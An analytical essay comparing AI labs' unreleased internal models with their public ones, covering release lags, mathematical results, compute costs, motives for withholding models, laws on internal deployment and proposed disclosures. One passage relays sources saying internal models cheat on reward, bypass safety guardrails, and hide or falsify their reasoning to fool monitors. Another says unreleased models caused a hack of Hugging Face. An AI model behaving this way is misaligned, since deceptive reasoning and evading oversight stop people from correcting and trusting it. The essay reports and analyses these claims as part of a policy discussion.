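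Mythos Preview is the best test of the range for new base models. Its partners waited six weeks, within the range. The public waited 15 weeks for a comparable model, slightly longer than three months, and about 18 weeks for one that stayed available. GPT-4's six-month delay is far outside the range, but it was three years earlier. The estimate of two to six weeks for updates remains untested because no update in the table has a known start date.

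A model's knowledge cutoff also puts an upper limit on how long its maker could have used it before release. Fable 5.1's knowledge extends to June 2026, so Anthropic can't have finished training it on that data before June, and it released the model on 1 September. Unless staff had been using an earlier version trained on older data, they could have had the model for at most three months, or two if the data ran to the end of June. The actual lag could be much shorter. Outsiders can make the same calculation for any model whose maker publishes a knowledge cutoff.

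The delay before a model's release also doesn't include how long the public then waits for the next one. Fable 5 was Anthropic's best public model for 84 days before Fable 5.1 replaced it, and Fable 5.1 was the best for at least two months before Fable 5.2. If staff had Fable 5.1 from the start of June, they had already had access for about five months when Fable 5.2 came out in November. At twice the normal pace, Anthropic could have made as much as ten months' worth of normal progress in that time, even though customers never waited more than about three months for a new version.

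## How strong are the unreleased models, and why are they held back?

Mills reported for Axios in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Outsiders can't run those models, but since August they have seen some of the models' output, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and results on hundreds of other mathematical problems.

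### What insiders told Axios

The sources told Mills that recent advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made the internal models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Part of the problem comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. More capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safety guardrails. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a false account to satisfy the people monitoring them.

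Some staff think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. The companies are also debating whether to deploy future frontier models only internally.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company is also responsible for its own use of models, and that it may hold back even when this is costly. As Mills quotes them, neither company disputed having much stronger models or said whether it would keep future ones internal.

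Two dozen sources is a lot for a story like this, but "far more powerful" is not a measurement, and the employees most worried about a model are probably the most likely to talk to a journalist. A model could also be far better than the public one at mathematics but only slightly better at office work. The published discoveries add a little evidence because outsiders can examine them.

### What the unreleased models have found

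| Result | Lab | What is known about the effort | Nearest known work with a public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem, September 2026 | OpenAI | Up to 10,000 agents for 88 hours | Two mathematicians used AI on closely related problems for almost a year |
| Results on 372 open problems, October | OpenAI | On average, about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking each | GPT-6.2 Astra solved 15 open problems in three days |
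| Riemann hypothesis, November | Anthropic | One mathematician working with Claude, and a proof of over 250,000 pages | None |
| Invariant subspace problem, December | Anthropic | A five-page paper | None |
| Weaknesses in cryptography, December | Both | Withheld | None |

In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. The model did make progress on a related question, raising the share of zeros proven to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

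About three months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had proved the whole Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge also published millions of lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof.

Anthropic's internal models failed at a problem in August and helped solve it in November, which is the closest thing to a repeated test of them. But Anthropic hasn't shown that the two attempts had similar computing power or help from people, so the comparison isn't clean.

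The invariant subspace problem asks, roughly, whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model built a counterexample. The paper presenting it is only five pages long, which suggests that the model found a good idea, though it may have done so only after a very long search.

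The cryptographic findings matter more outside mathematics. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They plan to move their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

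In July, Anthropic had reported two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview, which was then under restricted access. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, whereas the December weaknesses are in cryptography that people already rely on. The December results look like a large advance in a few months, but some schemes are much easier to break than others, and outsiders cannot judge how hard the December ones were to break.

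The companies are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders can't test whether a public model would find the same weaknesses. In their joint statement, the companies say they are adding safeguards to both their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This suggests that they haven't ruled out that a public model could find the weaknesses.

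### A better model, or more computing power?

An impressive result can come from a better model or from spending far more compute on each problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result involved both.

On 1 September, OpenAI set an internal model to work on all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000 running at once, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). One of the problems is whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. After about 88 hours, the agents had a proof that a smooth outside force can make this happen. The Navier–Stokes work took about 130 billion output tokens and millions of dollars of compute, and the agents sent one another 2.7 million messages.

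A simple formula shows how much that many agents can help. If each attempt has a chance q of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A finished proof alone doesn't show how strong the model that produced it is, because a weaker model can match a stronger one by making more attempts. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt has a 63% chance of proving it within 10,000 attempts. A model that is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt has the same 63% chance with only 1,000 attempts.

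The formula requires some way to recognise a successful attempt. In mathematics, Lean can check a proof, but much of AI research has no equivalent because people often disagree about whether an idea was worth pursuing. Ten thousand agents may therefore help less with choosing a research direction than with finding a proof. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but OpenAI's agents shared their work, so they may have done better than it suggests.

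Compute can't make up for every weakness in a model, though. If each attempt had a one-in-a-billion chance of success, 10,000 attempts would raise the overall chance to only about one in 100,000. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI also reported a "step change" in its internal model's performance. The company described the model as significantly more capable in mathematics than GPT-6 Astra, which customers couldn't use until two days after the run began.

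The October results are stronger evidence of a better model because they took much less compute. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal frontier model, apparently the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof, and puts the compute for the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent.

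Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro uses 1–20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes proof took 130 billion tokens, which on those figures is 6,500 to 130,000 times as many as the average October result. Its 10,000 agents averaged 13 million tokens each, about as many as the model needed for a typical October result.

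The October release also provides a success rate, which the Navier–Stokes result cannot. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or about 9%. The model fully solved 63% of those, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement reported a rate of 45%, so these rates probably depend heavily on which problems the company chooses.

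OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for at least one of the most important October results, the model's proof that the function behind the Riemann hypothesis has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues infer from this that the proof needed far more than three hours of compute.

Releasing a model may not fully close the capability gap, because customers get the model but not the compute. A university department could buy three hours of ChatGPT Pro for a problem, but few could spend millions of dollars on one. Releasing the model would therefore have closed most of the gap for the typical October result, but much less of it for the Navier–Stokes proof.

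### Has a public model had the same task?

Neither lab appears to have published results for its best public model on the same problems with the same compute. The closest comparison is the work of Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who spent almost a year on problems closely related to Navier–Stokes. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which they ran mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Willison, they had a breakthrough on 15 August, about three weeks before OpenAI's agents produced their proof.

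Buckmaster and Alpöge's year is hard to compare with OpenAI's 88 hours because the two efforts differed in almost everything. The pair had expert judgement and a public model, while OpenAI had a newer model and thousands of agents. Alpöge works at Anthropic, so he may also have had access to a version of Claude that customers didn't.

The efforts may not have been independent, either. OpenAI started its run after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and Buckmaster says the run began only after information about the pair's work had reached the company. OpenAI says its researchers and agents didn't see that work before it was public, but the company can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

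After the internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, a public model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it. OpenAI had released Astra two days before the agents finished.

In November, a project called LuminaBench used the public GPT-6.2 Astra to solve 15 open problems in three days, according to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves 15 mathematical conjectures in 3 days* (2026). Customers therefore had a model that could do original mathematics less than two months after OpenAI's October release. But comparing 15 problems with 372 is weak evidence about the gap unless the problems were equally hard and the models had similar numbers of attempts.

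OpenAI could run a proper comparison fairly cheaply by trying GPT-6 Astra on all 4,000 problems, which would cost $400,000 to $4 million at $100 to $1,000 per problem. An outsider could try Astra on only the 372 that the internal model solved, without letting it search for the published proofs, for about $37,000 to $372,000. That test would be biased against Astra because it would leave out any problems that Astra could solve and the internal model couldn't. Still, the gap would look modest if Astra solved 200 of the 372 and very large if it solved five.

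The October announcement also makes it possible to estimate this model's release lag. OpenAI started using the model on 1 September, when it had been in training only since late August, and said in October that it was working to release it responsibly. The public waited two to three months if the model is GPT-6.2 Astra, or had already waited more than three months by 5 December if OpenAI still hasn't released it.

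Together, the discoveries make it very likely that both labs' best internal models are well ahead of their public ones in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about the gap in AI research ability, which matters most for the forecasts. The best evidence about that gap is still METR's assessment of Anthropic, most of which isn't public.

### Caution, or a head start in research?

In most of the forecasts, labs withhold models to benefit their own research, while the labs and their staff mostly cite safety. Outsiders have trouble telling these motives apart because a model that is very good at writing and testing code is both useful for AI research and good at hacking. Any lab that keeps such a model in-house out of caution also gets the research advantage.

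A new model may also be unreleased because it is unfinished. That would fully explain why customers couldn't use OpenAI's mathematics model in early September, when it had been in training for only about a week.

"Safety" covers at least two worries, misuse by customers and the model's own behaviour, and they lead to different predictions:

| What outsiders could look for | If the lab wants a research advantage | If it fears misuse by customers | If it fears the model's own behaviour |
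|---|---|---|---|
| Does the withheld model do AI research inside the lab? | As much as possible | Yes, with vetted staff | Little, and under close supervision |
| What does the lab hold back? | Skill at AI research | Skill at hacking and biology | The whole model |
| Does it delay its own training runs? | No | No | Yes |
| What does it do when a rival sells an equally good model? | Releases its own | May release, since attackers can use the rival's | Keeps withholding |

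The most useful thing to look for is whether a lab uses an unreleased model for its own research. Such use counts against only one of the safety explanations, that the lab fears the model's own behaviour, which is the fear Mills's sources described. Mills also reports that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, so withholding those models from customers didn't protect people outside the labs.

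The labs' actions so far don't clearly support a single motive for holding models back. Anthropic's staff used the unreleased Model 2 heavily, which is consistent with wanting a research advantage or fearing misuse. But Anthropic also postponed pretraining for a recent model to improve security, which slows its research and is hard to explain as an attempt to get ahead. The delay was only several weeks, though, which is a fairly small sacrifice, and a longer one would be more convincing.

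OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra fits the fear of misuse better. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company judged that the model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and released it broadly, but at first limited the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and wanted to show investors a growing business and assure governments that their models were safe, so even this caution may have been partly commercial.

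The labs have also been less secretive than we would expect if they were holding models back only to gain a research advantage. OpenAI advertised what its unreleased model could do in mathematics, although Stix and colleagues thought labs might stay quiet about new models to avoid intensifying the race. Any rival could use those results to estimate roughly how far ahead OpenAI was. OpenAI revealed much less about how it got the results. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts OpenAI had used and a summary of the model's attempts. A lab that wanted to impress investors and protect its methods would do the same.

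In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders keep models internal while its safety team worries. Mills describes a different conflict, in which employees want to withhold models and fear that executives will choose profit. If Mills is right, these labs' financial incentives mostly favor release. The gap can still widen, even if nobody at a lab wants a secret lead. If the cautious side blocks a model's release but not its internal use, the model will keep speeding up research without reaching the public.

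### What does the law entitle outsiders to know?

Regulators are entitled to some information about internal use, and the public to much less. Kwon and Casper compared the main laws as they stood in January 2026:

| Law | Does it cover internal use? | What must labs report? | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Quarterly risk summaries, in confidence, and incidents within 15 days | Leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined, and nobody independent checks the reports |
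| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Similar summaries, and incidents within 72 hours | The same gaps, plus no whistleblower protection |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, but disputed | A general safety framework, serious incidents, and a detailed report once a model goes on the market | An exception for research, and labs decide which changes are big enough to reassess |

SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models, and it protects certain employees who report problems. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act requires large developers to register, so the state will know which companies to watch, but registration doesn't reveal which models they have.

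Quarterly reporting is slow compared with model development. A lab that starts using a new model just after filing a summary can use that model for almost three months before the next summary is due. OpenAI's internal model solved a Millennium Prize problem at most about two weeks after its training began.

Kwon and Casper say the deeper problem is that most of these rules assume a finished product with a release date. Staff can keep retraining an internal system and connecting it to other systems without ever producing a version that obviously needs a new assessment. Regulators also can't ask about a model they don't know exists. Kwon and Casper compare this with the oversight of nuclear plants, where American inspectors work on site, and of drug companies, which must submit trial plans and results before they can sell a drug.

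A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators demand a company's code and model weights, but they could enforce the law only when the company released a system to outsiders. A lab that kept its strongest model to itself would avoid enforcement.

Lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment, and Pistillo sets out the arguments. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, which can include doing so for its own use. It can also apply if people in the EU use the system's output. For example, if an American lab used an unreleased model to write software that it then sold in Europe, supporters of a broad reading of the Act could argue that the model's output is in use there, even though no European can use the model.

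However, the Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into service. A lab could argue that a model used only to help design other models fits both exemptions. If courts agreed, the Act would not cover the internal use that matters most to the forecasts. The argument would be weaker for a model that also did the company's accounts or wrote code for its commercial products, because research would no longer be its sole purpose.

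### What should labs disclose?

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of disclosures that would fill many of these gaps. Labs would compare their internal and public models on benchmarks and report what share of their internal AI use runs on internally deployed models. They would describe what tasks those models do and how long the models usually work unsupervised, whether seconds, hours or days. They would also report what share of changes to their training process a human expert reviews, roughly how many employees can use the models, and which uses are forbidden.

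Several of these figures would help show why a lab is withholding a model. If a lab said a model was too unpredictable to sell but reported that it handled 80% of the lab's AI research and worked for days without supervision, the safety explanation would be hard to believe. The explanation would be much more credible if the lab reported that a few dozen people used the model only for testing. For the figures to show this, labs would need to report unreleased models separately from public ones that they also use internally.

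Benchmark scores would measure the capability gap better if labs also reported the compute spent on each problem. Charnock and colleagues recognise that extra compute can raise a model's performance far beyond what its training would suggest. A lab could report two scores for each model, one at a price an ordinary customer might pay and one with as much compute as its own researchers use. The first would show how much better the unreleased model is, and the second would show how much the lab gains from having more compute.

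They suggest new benchmark scores after every major internal update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. This seems manageable because labs already run such tests for releases, and Anthropic published detailed results for Mythos Preview without making it generally available. Anthropic also reported that its staff thought the model made them about four times as productive on average.

Disclosure also has risks. A public report that a lab had moved much of its compute to internal research could push its competitors to do the same. Details of how a lab monitors its models could help attackers, or a misaligned model, avoid the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing only broad summaries, sometimes after a short delay, and giving the sensitive figures to regulators or trusted auditors in confidence.

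Outside checks can find problems that a lab has missed. A METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. But when checks are confidential, the public has to rely on the checker's judgement, as it did with METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research speed. A regulator could reduce that reliance by publishing a few figures in the same form for every lab, such as how many months passed between the first internal use of its best model and the release of a public model that matches it.
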